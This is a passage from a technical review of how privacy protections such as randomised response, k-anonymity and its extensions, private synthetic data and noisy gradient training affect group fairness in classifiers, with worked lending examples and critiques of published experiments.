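Apart from the effect on proxies, randomising several columns reduces disparity at a higher ε than randomising one because the group column itself becomes noisier for the same total budget.

Under joint randomisation with K possible combinations, the app reports the true combination e^ε times as often as any particular false one. Suppose m of the combinations share each value of sex, so that K = 2m. A report with the correct sex is either the true combination or one of m − 1 false ones, and a report with the wrong sex is one of m false ones. The budget that the app in effect spends on sex is therefore

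$$\varepsilon_{\text{sex}}=\ln\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+m-1}{m}.$$

The artificial data set has columns with two, two and three values, so there are 12 combinations and m = 6. At ε = 2, the effective budget for the group column is 0.73, so people report their group truthfully 67% of the time, rather than the 88% they would if it were the only randomised column. Comparing the two settings at the same ε therefore sets a noisy group column against a fairly accurate one.

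The same arithmetic may explain a difference that Makhlouf and colleagues found between separate and joint randomisation. The two methods gave the same disparity at small ε but not at large ε. On Compas at ε = 4, the size of the equal opportunity gap was 0.09 with separate randomisation and 0.27 with joint. On Adult at ε = 8, joint randomisation gave a slightly smaller gap, 0.38 against 0.43. They attribute this to the dependence between the sensitive columns, which is low in Compas and high in Adult, and recommend joint randomisation when the columns are strongly related.

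The number of categories would produce the same pattern. The Compas experiment randomised race, sex and age. If age has three categories, as in a common version of the data, race gets a budget of 1.14 at ε = 4 under separate randomisation and 2.3 under joint randomisation. Race is then correct in 76% of reports with the separate method and 91% with the joint one. The separate method, which makes the race column noisier, has the smaller gap. Recording age in years would change the percentages, but joint randomisation would still be more revealing.

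Adult has far more combinations, about 212,000 if sex, race, marital status, country and age keep their original categories. At ε = 8, joint randomisation would then report the true combination only 1.4% of the time. It would report sex correctly 51% of the time, compared with 53% for the separate method. At ε = 16, the joint method would report sex correctly 99% of the time. Grouping ages or countries would change these numbers, and dependence between the columns may also matter. Comparing the two methods at equal noise on the group column could distinguish the two explanations, but none of the three studies does that.

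### Splitting the budget by number of categories

In separate randomisation someone has to decide how much budget each column gets. The usual rule divides it equally. Arcolezi and colleagues proposed dividing it in proportion to the number of categories k, so that column j gets

$$\varepsilon_j=\varepsilon\,\frac{k_j}{\sum_i k_i}.$$

Makhlouf and colleagues then used this rule for their separate method. The rule exists because a column with many categories needs a larger budget to carry any information. On Adult, Arcolezi and colleagues randomised sex, race, native country and age, which have 122 categories in total. The table shows how often the randomised value in each column is correct at a total ε of 8, calculated from the formula for randomised response.

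| Column | Categories | Correct, equal split | Correct, proportional split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 88% | 53% |
| Race | 5 | 65% | 26% |
| Native country | 41 | 16% | 27% |
| Age | 74 | 9% | 64% |

The proportional rule gives sex 1/61 of the privacy budget. Even at ε = 50, which offers the whole record no meaningful privacy, sex has a budget of 0.82 and is reported wrongly about 30% of the time.

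Arcolezi and colleagues found that the proportional rule kept fairness on Adult better than the baseline across the whole range of ε, while with the equal split it returned to the baseline at large ε. They conclude that the proportional rule generally gives a better balance between privacy, accuracy and fairness. The fairness gain follows from the table, because the rule nearly deletes the sex column whatever the total ε. A lender could get the same effect by giving sex a small budget directly. The two rules performed similarly on LSAC, where no randomised column has more than five categories, and the equal split preserved more accuracy on ACSCoverage.

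Arcolezi and colleagues also compared seven ways of randomising a column. In generalised randomised response, the person reports a single category, while in subset selection they report a set of categories, which is more likely to include the true category than any other. RAPPOR and optimal unary encoding turn the answer into a row of yes-or-no bits, one per category, and randomise each bit independently. A related method adds random noise to each bit and keeps those above a threshold. Two hashing methods map the categories to a smaller set of codes and then randomise the code.

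Generalised randomised response and subset selection gave the best overall balance on all three data sets. The other methods can produce contradictory reports. With RAPPOR at ε = 2, for instance, about 20% of reports about sex mark the person as both a man and a woman, and another 20% as neither. The hashing method with only two codes had the worst accuracy everywhere. But all seven methods changed fairness in much the same direction.

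### How large the effect was with four randomised columns

On Adult, with an income cut-off of $26,000, the baseline model had a statistical disparity of 0.37. At ε = 0.25, with all four columns close to random, the disparity fell to about 0.34, and the ratio of women's approval rate to men's rose from 0.44 to about 0.48. These figures imply baseline approval rates of about 66% for men and 29% for women. They also imply that the noise raised the women's rate by roughly two percentage points and hardly changed the men's. Accuracy and the other performance measures fell by about one point.

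Removing almost all information about sex, race, country and age left more than nine tenths of the disparity in place. Arcolezi and colleagues left the other six columns exact. The Adult dataset includes marital status, occupation and household role, with categories such as "husband" and "wife", and if these were among the six, they would explain why so much disparity remained. Makhlouf and colleagues randomised a larger share of their models' inputs, including marital status, which fits with the greater reductions they saw. The number of randomised columns therefore matters less than how much the other columns still reveal about the sensitive attributes.

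Fairness improved slightly except on ACSCoverage, where the groups are people with and without a disability. The model was already more accurate for the group that Arcolezi and colleagues treat as disadvantaged, and the noise widened the accuracy gap from −0.17 to −0.3. This fits poorly with the title's claim of "no disparate impact", because accuracy by group is the measure that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had used. In further runs, Arcolezi and colleagues randomly chose two to six columns to randomise each time, always including the group column, and report similar trends.

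### Moving the cut-off for a positive label

The usual income cut-off in Adult is $50,000, but a reconstructed version includes the actual incomes, so researchers can put the cut-off anywhere. Makhlouf and colleagues trained models with cut-offs of $10,000, about $26,000 and $50,000, chosen to make roughly three quarters, a half and a quarter of the labels positive. They did the same with the risk score in Compas and the outcome in their artificial data.

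The rule of thumb comes from this experiment. The noise mainly raised women's rate of favourable predictions at the $10,000 and $26,000 cut-offs, and mainly lowered men's at $50,000. Accuracy also fell mostly for women at the two lower cut-offs and mostly for men at the highest.

In the majority-vote model the two results occur together, because reversing a cell's decision always lowers accuracy for the group in that cell. At a low cut-off, the women who gain favourable predictions come mostly from cells in which most women earned less than the cut-off. In lending, this would mean that women get more loans, but more than half of the additional loans go to women who default.

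Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that an organisation can use the outcome distribution to guess which group the noise will affect. This is practical because the lender knows its customers' repayment records exactly and can count them without knowing anyone's sex.

At the $10,000 cut-off, training on noisy data widened the baseline's small gap in false positive rates. The accuracy gap at the middle cut-off grew in the same way. Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that noise can create a disparity where the baseline is already fair. One possible reason is that unequal treatment and a composition effect cancelled out in the baseline, so removing the unequal treatment exposed the composition effect.

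Different choices of label also make results on the same data set hard to compare. The baseline disparity on Adult is 0.37 in the experiment of Arcolezi and colleagues and at most 0.09 in that of Makhlouf and Arcolezi, largely because 82% of the labels in the latter are positive. With so many positives, the model approves nearly everyone, which leaves little disparity for the noise to remove. A reader of only the later paper might conclude that noise has a negligible effect on Adult, while a reader of only the earlier one might conclude that Adult is a very unequal data set on which noise barely helps.

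The Compas label is questionable because the models learn to predict another tool's risk scores, not whether the person reoffended. The equal opportunity gap therefore compares how often the model agrees with that tool about defendants the tool rated low-risk in each racial group. If the tool is biased, a model can have a gap of zero and be just as biased.

### Independent checks

The closest thing to an independent replication is a 2025 study by Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, who repeated the LightGBM experiment on LSAC and on Adult with the $26,000 cut-off. They averaged over 20 random seeds and added 95% confidence intervals. They randomised one attribute at a time: sex, race, a combination of race and sex with ten groups, or family income. Accuracy with randomised response stayed close to the baseline's, as in the earlier studies. They mainly studied a form of noise designed to reduce disparity,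 which produced smaller gaps than randomised response at large ε and similar gaps at small ε.

They also found larger gaps when there were more groups, which they attributed to greater differences between the groups. Part of the increase comes from measuring the gap as the largest pairwise difference. Ten groups have 45 pairwise differences, and the largest of 45 noisy numbers tends to be bigger than a single one.

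Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also cite a 2025 journal article by Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi, which again reports improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. The article adds to the evidence but does not independently confirm it.

All of these comparisons use ensembles of decision trees, which can learn an effect for a combination such as "woman, low income" that differs from the separate effects of sex and income. In a basic logistic regression, noise on the sex column would shrink that column's weight for all profiles, so approval rates might respond differently. Arcolezi and colleagues suggest testing deep neural networks next.

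None of these comparisons uses noise-corrected training, which could bring back much of the baseline's disparity. With the Adult experiment's 45,849 records, that correction would be fairly reliable for the sex column at ε = 1. But under the proportional split of a total ε of 1, sex gets only ε = 0.016, and correcting for that much noise would magnify sampling errors about 120 times.

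## Experiments with randomised features and labels, and with anonymised tables

Carey and colleagues did correct for the noise. In some runs they randomised only the labels, in others three features (age, sex and race), and in others all four columns. They left the test records unaltered.

Two of the tasks use 2018 survey data from California. One is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 (189,954 records, comparing men with women), and the other is to predict whether a person has a job (112,569 records, comparing white with non-white people). Two image tasks cover label noise only. One is to recognise gender in 23,705 photographs of faces, and the other is to read handwritten digits on red or blue backgrounds, where the colour stands in for a demographic group. The privacy budget ε ranged from 0.001 to 5 per column, so randomising four columns at ε = 1 uses a total budget of 4. The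 results are averages over 100 runs for the survey data and five for the images.

### Recovering the original distribution

If the lender's app randomises both sex and repayment at ε = 1, each is recorded correctly 73% of the time. A man who repaid has a 53% chance of being recorded correctly in both columns, a 20% chance of appearing as a woman who repaid, a 20% chance of appearing as a man who defaulted, and a 7% chance of appearing as a woman who defaulted. The other three kinds of customer have the same chances of an error in one column or both.

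| | True number | Expected number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid | 30 | 26.7 |
| Men who defaulted | 20 | 23.3 |
| Women who repaid | 25 | 25.6 |
| Women who defaulted | 25 | 24.4 |

The true repayment rates are 60% and 50%, but in the reports they are about 53% and 51%. Because the lender knows the probabilities, it has four equations in four unknowns and can solve them. In general, if π lists the true share of every combination of values and λ lists the expected shares among the reports, then

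$$\lambda = P\pi,\qquad \hat\pi = P^{-1}\lambda,$$

where P holds the probability of each report given each true combination. Since the app randomises the columns independently, the lender can undo them one at a time. For a yes-or-no column the inverse is

$$P_j^{-1}=\frac{1}{2p-1}\begin{pmatrix}p & -(1-p)\\ -(1-p) & p\end{pmatrix}.$$

Undoing the label noise first gives 28.7 men and 26.3 women who repaid. Then undoing the noise on sex gives 30 men and 25 women, as in the original data.

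The actual numbers of reports differ from the expected numbers by chance, and each inversion can magnify those differences by a factor of up to 1/(2p − 1). At ε = 1, the maximum factor is 2.2 for one column and 22 for four. At ε = 0.1, it is 20 for one column and 160,000 for four, which is more than the number of records in the employment task. Some estimated shares then come out negative, and the lender has to replace them with zero or something similar before training on them.

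The method also needs one entry for every combination of values, so it cannot be used for images. For these, Carey and colleagues used forward loss correction, which applies the flip probabilities to the model's predictions. If the model gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a woman, the app would report "woman" with probability 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.68. Training compares the noisy label with 0.68 instead of 0.9. With enough data, the best model under this objective is the one that clean labels would have produced.

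### Small differences in accuracy loss

For each group, Carey and colleagues measured the absolute change in accuracy between the baseline model and the model trained on obfuscated data. They defined disparity as the absolute difference between the two groups' changes and counted values up to 0.20 as no disparate impact. The largest disparities across all models and values of ε are below.

| Randomised | Income | Employment | Faces | Digits |
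|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.114 |
| Three features | 0.056 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Features and labels | 0.044 | 0.084 | – | – |

All of them are well under 0.20, which is the basis for the paper's title. The result for labels matches theory, because flipping everyone's labels at the same rate does not change the majority outcome.

The largest disparity, for digits, comes from noise so strong that the models learned almost nothing. Without noise, one model correctly classified 86% of the digits on red backgrounds and 76% of those on blue. At ε = 0.001 it classified 12% and 13% correctly, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. The red group lost more accuracy because it started higher. As ε approaches zero, accuracy for both groups falls to chance, and the disparity becomes the difference between their baseline accuracies. The measure therefore counts the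 closing of an accuracy gap as a disparity.

### The employment results

Even when accuracy changes by similar amounts for two groups, one can end up much worse off in relative terms. On the employment task, with only the labels randomised, accuracy changed by the following amounts, in percentage points.

| Model | Baseline accuracy, white / non-white | Change at ε = 1, white / non-white | Change at ε = 5, white / non-white |
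|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.5% / 62.6% | 1.8 / 5.0 | 1.8 / 4.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 59.0% / 62.2% | 2.3 / 6.5 | 2.3 / 6.5 |
| LightGBM | 59.9% / 63.0% | 3.5 / 6.2 | 3.2 / 5.8 |

If these changes are losses, non-white people lost nearly three times as much accuracy as white people with the first two models. With Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent within each outcome, accuracy for non-white people was 12 points above a coin toss. The noisy model lost more than half of that margin, compared with a quarter of the margin for white people. Carey and colleagues wanted to ensure that minority groups do not lose more than others for the same privacy, and by that standard the employment results look worse than a disparity of 0.042 suggests.

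The baselines are so weak that the test was almost certain to pass. The best accuracy on the employment task is 63%, so if one group's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, and the other's stayed at 63%, the disparity would be only 0.13. A disparity of 0.20 would require accuracy below chance for one group or well above the baseline for the other.

The absolute values don't show whether accuracy rose or fell. At very small ε it must have fallen, since it ends up near 50%. At larger ε it could have risen for one group or both. If accuracy rose by five points for men and fell by five for women, the published disparity would be zero.

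The changes in the table barely depend on the noise, which is more puzzling. The app flips 27% of the labels at ε = 1 and only 0.7% at ε = 5, yet logistic regression changes by nearly the same amount in both cases. On the income task, logistic regression's disparity is similarly 0.044 at every ε from 1 upwards when the features, or both the features and the labels, are noisy. With noisy labels alone, it is 0.044 at ε = 1 and still 0.023 at ε = 5. On the image tasks, however, which used the other correction, accuracy returns almost to the baseline at ε = 5.

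At moderate ε, something other than the flips probably causes most of the change, and the correction step is the obvious candidate. The baseline model trained on the original records, while the other trained on data rebuilt from an estimated distribution. Running the correction on records without noise would show whether it is the cause. Without that test, the survey results provide little evidence of how randomised response itself affects the two groups at ε = 1 or above.

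### The 0.20 cut-off

Carey and colleagues took the cut-off from the four-fifths rule in American employment law, and they concede that it is an imperfect measure. Under that rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat it as a sign of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. (The rule's own standing is now weaker, since the US Office of Personnel Management, or OPM, dropped the guidelines that contain it from its hiring regulations in 2026.)

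The rule concerns the ratio of selection rates, not the difference between them. A lender that approves 58% of men and 40% of women has a ratio of 0.69 and breaks the rule, although the difference of 0.18 is below 0.20. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to changes in accuracy. With Naive Bayes on the employment task, again assuming the changes are losses, the ratio of the two groups' remaining accuracies is 0.98, which would pass, but the ratio of their losses is 0.35, which would fail.

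All three fairness measures can also change greatly even when accuracy changes by the same amount for each group. In the loan example used to introduce those measures, with 100 men and 100 women, if noise leads the lender to approve ten more men who will default and refuse ten more women who would have repaid, accuracy falls by ten points for each sex. The disparity in accuracy loss is therefore zero.

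| Measure | Baseline model | After the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical disparity | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Equalised odds gap | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The experiment therefore cannot show whether correction restores the baseline's disparity in loan approvals, as the theory predicts for a randomised sex column.

### k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness

Organisations that publish or share tables of personal records often replace exact values with broader ones, instead of randomising them, and delete records that are still too unusual. They do this because columns such as age and postcode, known as quasi-identifiers, can single a person out when combined, even though none of them names anyone. Six of the lender's customers might look like this.

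| Customer | Original age and postcode | Published age and postcode | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23, 4101 | 20–39, 41** | yes |
| 2 | 27, 4108 | 20–39, 41** | yes |
| 3 | 38, 4103 | 20–39, 41** | yes |
| 4 | 45, 4207 | 40–59, 42** | yes |
| 5 | 49, 4202 | 40–59, 42** | no |
| 6 | 58, 4209 | 40–59, 42** | no |

Records with the same published quasi-identifiers form an equivalence class, and this table has two such classes. A table is k-anonymous if every class has at least k records, so this one is 3-anonymous. Someone who knows that customer 1 is 23 and lives in 4101 can narrow the search to three records but no further.

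That person still learns that customer 1 repaid, because everyone in the class did. To prevent this, l-diversity requires each class to contain at least l well-represented values of the confidential column, here repayment. The first class has only one value, so the table is not 2-diverse. (Papers on anonymisation call the confidential column the "sensitive attribute", which in fairness research means the group.)

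Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, also proposed requiring the distribution of the confidential column in each class to lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. For a yes-or-no column, the distance is the difference in the share of yeses. Two thirds of the six customers repaid, compared with everyone in the first class and a third of the second, so both distances are one third. The table meets the condition for t = 0.4 but not for t = 0.3.

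Merging the two classes would make the table 6-anonymous and 2-diverse and reduce the distance to zero, but it would also remove everything the lender could have learned from age and postcode. None of the three conditions involves random noise with known probabilities, so the lender has no noise process to invert.

### Larger gaps on anonymised tables

Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups*, trained classifiers on tables that met each of these conditions. They used Adult, Compas and a random tenth of ACSIncome, a much larger successor to Adult; the sample covered about 160,000 people. They treated every column except the label as a quasi-identifier, raised k as high as 100 and let the procedure delete up to 20% of the records. Their main classifier was XGBoost, another method that builds decision trees one after another, and they averaged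 results over 40 runs.

On Adult, at k = 100, the statistical disparity between men and women rose from 0.38 to almost 0.68 with both k-anonymity and t-closeness. The "equalised odds difference" rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8. The paper uses this name for the difference in true positive rates alone, which is the equal opportunity gap. A gap of 0.8 means that the model recognised at least 80% of the high-earning men and at most 20% of the high-earning women.

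This is the source of the headline finding that anonymisation can worsen group fairness up to fourfold. The factor is large in good part because the equal opportunity gap started small. Statistical disparity rose by 0.30 but less than doubled. If the equal opportunity gap had started at 0.05 and risen by the same 0.6, the increase would have been thirteenfold. The rise in percentage points is a better guide, and it is very large.

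The effects were milder in the other comparisons. With race as the sensitive attribute on Adult, both gaps rose slightly at some values of k. On Compas and ACSIncome, at least two of the three group measures (these two gaps and the difference in accuracy) got worse, for both sex and race.

### A possible reason for the larger gaps

Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues attribute the widening to distortion of the relationship between group, features and outcome, and leave a theoretical account to future work. The theory of noisy features suggests a more specific mechanism, which is that when noise obscures income or occupation, a model may rely on whatever still predicts the outcome, including sex.

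Suppose 70 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have high incomes. Among both men and women, 90% of those with high incomes repay, and 30% of those with low incomes do. The lender predicts the majority outcome for each group of records it cannot tell apart.

| Columns the lender can still see | Who gets a loan | Statistical disparity | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and sex | everyone with a high income | 0.40 | 0.31 |
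| Income only | everyone with a high income | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Sex only | all men, no women | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | everyone | 0 | 0 |

Without the income column, the lender approves every man and refuses every woman, because 72% of the men repay and 48% of the women do. The outcome depends entirely on which columns the procedure blurs. The gaps on Adult moved a long way towards the third row, which would make sense if sex or a close proxy, such as a household role of "husband" or "wife", survived the blurring. For race, the group column may have been less useful to a model without the other columns.

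Randomising columns had a strikingly different effect on very similar data. When Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi randomised sex, race, country and age in Adult almost completely, the disparity fell slightly, from 0.37 to about 0.34. They left the other columns exact, whereas anonymisation blurred those too.

The two experiments also differ in their test data. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues blurred the test records in the same way as the training records, so the anonymised model was trained on poorer data and also had less information about each applicant it assessed. The widening therefore combines two effects that a test on unblurred records would separate. Some blurring of the test records is unavoidable, since a model trained only on the band "20–39" cannot use an exact age of 23. But a lender with exact details about its applicants would have to discard them to use such a model,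 and it might prefer not to.

Measures of individual fairness, which check whether similar people get similar predictions, mostly improved. People whose published records have become identical necessarily get the same prediction. In the third row of the table above, every man gets the same answer whatever his income, which looks consistent but does not help the women. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as real gains in equal treatment.

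### When the extra conditions have an effect

By default, the label on Adult was whether a person earned more than the median, so about half the labels were positive. No equivalence class can then be further than about 0.5 from the overall distribution, even if everyone in it has the same label, so a t of 0.5 or 0.55 adds almost nothing to k-anonymity. That probably explains why k-anonymity and t-closeness gave such similar gaps at k = 100, and why one measure of individual fairness got worse under k-anonymity and 0.55-closeness but improved under 2-diversity and 0.45-closeness. The paper recommends k = 10 with t = 0.5 as a moderate setting, but when the labels are evenly split, this is almost the same as k = 10 alone.

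With 2-diversity, accuracy was lowest at k = 2 and recovered as k grew, although stronger privacy would be expected to lower accuracy. An equivalence class of two records must contain one of each label, so the model cannot learn from it which label is more likely. A class of ten can have nine records with one label and one with the other, so the model can still learn which label is more common there.

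### Deleted records, label cut-offs and data size

Deleting some records means the rest need less blurring. If the procedure is not allowed to delete records, a single 90-year-old with a rare occupation can force it to widen the categories for everybody. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues could not reach high values of k when they capped deletions at 15% of the records or less.

Anonymisation deletes unusual records, which may come disproportionately from small groups. However, when the researchers varied the limit on deletions from 10% to 50% at k = 10, the effect on group fairness was mixed. On Adult with race as the sensitive attribute, moderate deletion narrowed the gaps slightly, while on ACSIncome they stayed the same or grew. Accuracy usually held steady or improved a little. The paper suggests that deletion removes noisy records, though less blurring of the remaining records could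 have the same effect.

They also set the income cut-off at every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th. For both the baseline and the anonymised models, the group gaps were widest when the labels were evenly split, and anonymisation widened them across the range. In the experiments with randomised columns, by contrast, moving the cut-off mainly changed which group's approval rate shifted. Based on their result, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues advise practitioners to avoid splitting labels at the median and to prefer a cut-off below the 30th or above the 70th percentile.

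This advice is hard to accept. If 90% of labels are positive, a model approves nearly everyone, which leaves little room for a gap of any kind. The lower number is not evidence that the model is better at treating men and women alike. A lender also can't choose what counts as repaying a loan just to get a better fairness score.

Training on anything from 10% to 100% of the records made little difference to the gaps, even though larger tables should need less blurring because it is easier to find k similar people in them. A tenfold increase was evidently not enough to make a visible difference, perhaps because treating every column as a quasi-identifier leaves most people unusual even in a table of 160,000. LightGBM, random forests and a neural network gave much the same results as XGBoost.

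## Experiments with synthetic data and noisy training under a trusted curator

A lender that already holds its customers' true records can protect them without randomising anything on their phones. It keeps the records and adds noise to whatever it publishes, such as a table of counts, a set of artificial records or a trained classifier. The customers have to trust the lender with the originals, so privacy researchers call it a trusted curator. The guarantee compares two versions of the data set, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A procedure M satisfies differential privacy with budget ε if, for every set S of possible outputs,

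$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

Many procedures meet a slightly weaker version of differential privacy that allows a tiny probability δ of failure. Further calculations on the published output use no more of the privacy budget, so anyone can train any number of classifiers on private synthetic data.

A curator needs to add far less noise than a phone app does. Suppose the lender wants to count the women among its 1,000 customers at ε = 1. A curator can add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the true count, while an estimate from randomised response has a standard deviation of about 30.

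The curator adds noise of the same scale to small and large counts, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. If the lender publishes 50 tables and splits a privacy budget of 1 equally among them, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 71, which is 1.4% of a count of 5,000 but more than the whole of a count of 50.

### Private synthetic data

The curator makes private synthetic data by fitting a noisy model of the records and drawing artificial records from it. The noise can distort any column and any relationship between columns.

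Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, compared three synthetic data generators. PrivBayes chooses a network of related columns and adds noise to their joint counts. The other two train a pair of neural networks against each other, one to produce records and the other to distinguish them from real ones. DP-WGAN adds noise while training the second network. PATE-GAN trains several "teacher" networks on separate slices of the data, has them vote on whether a record looks real, and adds noise to the votes. For each setting, the researchers trained ten generators, drew ten data sets from each, fitted a logistic regression to every data set, and tested it on real records.

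Experiments on Adult and on Texas hospital records varied the smaller sex's share of the data from 50% down to 1%, keeping half of each sex's labels positive. PrivBayes made the groups more equal in size (the "Robin Hood" effect). PATE-GAN made them less equal (the "Matthew" effect, in which the rich get richer) and, except at ε = 0.01, produced hardly any records of the smaller group when its share was below 10% on Adult or 25% on Texas. DP-WGAN roughly preserved the shares when ε was above 0.1.

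Ganev and colleagues trace the Robin Hood effect to PrivBayes replacing negative noisy counts with zero. In the example with 50 tables, suppose 50 women with some profile repaid and 10 defaulted. After noise and truncation, the expected counts are about 59 and 30, so the group grows by about half and its apparent repayment rate falls from 83% to 66%. More than a quarter of such tables would show more defaulters than repayers. The same noise would have almost no effect on a group of men in which 5,000 repaid and 1,000 defaulted.

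The smaller group lost more accuracy than the larger group with all three generators, whether its share of the synthetic data had grown or shrunk. When the researchers divided people by the combination of age, sex and race, almost every group lost accuracy.

But a larger accuracy loss for the smaller group does not necessarily widen the accuracy gap. On Adult, the classifier trained on real data was more accurate for women than for men at every group share. If women lose more accuracy than men, the gap therefore narrows at first and widens only after women's accuracy falls below men's.

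At ε of 0.1 or less, PATE-GAN created a relationship between sex and the outcome, although the researchers had balanced the labels so that none existed. A classifier trained on the synthetic records could learn to approve men and women at different rates with no basis in the original data. The study did not measure approval rates.

### How much of the harm comes from privacy

Synthetic data can be inaccurate even without privacy noise. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) separated this inaccuracy from the effect of the noise, using nearly 490,000 American census survey records in which white people outnumber black people about ten to one. They compared PrivBayes with two other generators based on noisy counts, MST and AIM. MST links the columns in a tree and measures only the pairs that the tree joins. AIM repeatedly selects informative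 sets of columns to measure and can represent more complex relationships. The table shows how much AUC an income classifier lost, in hundredths, when it trained on synthetic records instead of real ones.

| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| AIM, no privacy noise | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1 | 2.23 | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.31 |
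| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 2.41 | 1.80 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 7.93 | 10.35 | 8.03 | 9.95 |
| MST, no privacy noise | 7.94 | 10.36 | 8.02 | 9.93 |

Privacy noise made no difference to MST. Its tree is too simple for these data, and the simplification causes larger losses for women than for men. With AIM, black people lost more than white people of the same sex, but most of that difference was there without noise. With PrivBayes, stronger privacy made the losses more equal, because white people's losses rose towards black people's. Andrey and colleagues say one cannot generally predict whether privacy noise will widen or narrow the differences between groups.

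Their experiments on artificial data point to two causes that can add up. A group with few records suffers larger sampling errors and relatively more noise. A group with more complicated relationships between columns loses more when the generator can represent only simple ones. Fitting a separate generator to each group reduces the second problem but can worsen the first. With AIM at ε = 10, separate generators reduced black women's loss from 1.27 to 0.75, but at ε = 1 they raised it from 1.91 to 2.71.

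Results on group fairness itself are mixed. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) review two earlier comparisons. One, from 2022, found that most of the four private generators it tested made classifiers less fair, though MST did better than the neural-network generators. The other, from 2024, found that count-based generators often maintained or improved group fairness. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also ran their own experiments with AIM and MST on four data sets, using ε from 0.05 to 20 and real test records, and they conclude that privacy "can exacerbate group disparities".

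They also report that standard fairness corrections can partly undo this harm. On data from AIM, the corrections reduced the equal opportunity gap by 0.12 on average and the statistical disparity by 0.09, while the accuracy gap grew by 0.02. But these figures compare private data with and without a correction. A correction could reduce disparities that were already there even if privacy had done no harm, so the averages do not show how much privacy contributed.

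### Small gaps from weak classifiers

*Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) concludes that adding privacy does not make synthetic data less fair. The main evidence is that the statistical disparity stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 at ε = 1, 10 and 1,000. These disparities were measured after the generators had been altered to cut links between the sensitive attribute and the outcome, so the result is mostly evidence that the cuts work under privacy noise.

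They also report disparities for XGBoost classifiers trained on unaltered MST data and tested on real people. Stronger privacy came with a smaller disparity. On Adult it was 0.068 at ε = 1 and 0.073 at ε = 10, and on Compas it was 0.109 and 0.190. However, the classifiers' accuracy was within a percentage point of that from always predicting the more common outcome. On Adult, that means predicting a low income for everybody, which gives a disparity of zero.

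A large part of an apparent fairness gain can come from the classifier being weaker. In a further study of 11 data sets, Golob and colleagues scrambled the labels of synthetic records until the classifier's AUC had fallen as much as it would under a fairness cut. For one generator without privacy protection, scrambling alone narrowed the gap 98% as much as the strictest cut did. In 47% of runs, a neural-network generator with noisy training gave every record the same outcome. A classifier trained on such data is useless, although it treats everyone equally, because it predicts that outcome for everyone.

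In the runs that Golob and colleagues checked on Adult, the private generators based on noisy counts never included a direct link between the sensitive attributes and income. A classifier trained on such data can still learn a disparity through proxies, but it is less likely to treat a man and a woman with otherwise identical features differently.

### Noisy gradient training

A curator can also train the classifier on the original records and add noise during training. A training algorithm improves a model in small steps. At each step it calculates a gradient for each record in a batch, which indicates how to change the model's weights to fit that record better, and moves the weights accordingly. DP-SGD makes two changes to each step. It first shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, and then adds normal noise to the sum:

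$$\tilde g=\sum_{i}g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I).$$

Clipping limits how much any one person can influence a step, so that noise in proportion to C is enough to hide anyone's presence.

Suppose a batch contains 900 men and 100 women, and the model's single weight suits the men fairly well and the women badly. Each man's gradient has length 0.5 and pulls the weight down, while each woman's has length 5 and pulls it up. Without clipping, the women's total pull of 500 exceeds the men's 450, so the weight moves up. Clipping at C = 1 cuts the women's total to 100 and leaves the men's at 450. The weight then moves towards the value that suits the men best, and stops only when the men's average pull has fallen to 0.11, where their total equals the women's. The added noise makes the weight's path less steady and can hide what remains of the women's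 signal. Adding more customers in the same proportions reduces the effect of the noise but not of the clipping.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov identified both mechanisms in 2019. In their example, a model trained privately to recognise gender in photographs was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger than in the non-private model. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes adjusting the clipping for each group according to how much it distorts that group's gradients, which reduced the unequal losses in its experiments. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* derives a bound on each group's error that depends on clipping, the group's share of the data, and the strength of the group's distinguishing features relative to the noise.

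Group size also mattered when Ganev and colleagues trained a private logistic regression on the real Adult records, using a method that adds noise to the training objective rather than to the gradients. The fewer women the data included, the less noise it took for women to lose more accuracy than men.

| Women's share of the records | Women lost more than men at |
|---|---|
| 50% | ε ≤ 0.1 |
| 25% or 10% | ε ≤ 1 |
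| 5% | ε ≤ 10 |
| 1% | ε ≤ 100 |

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) tested private training on variants of six data sets and found that it left some groups, often under-represented ones, with accuracy close to random guessing.

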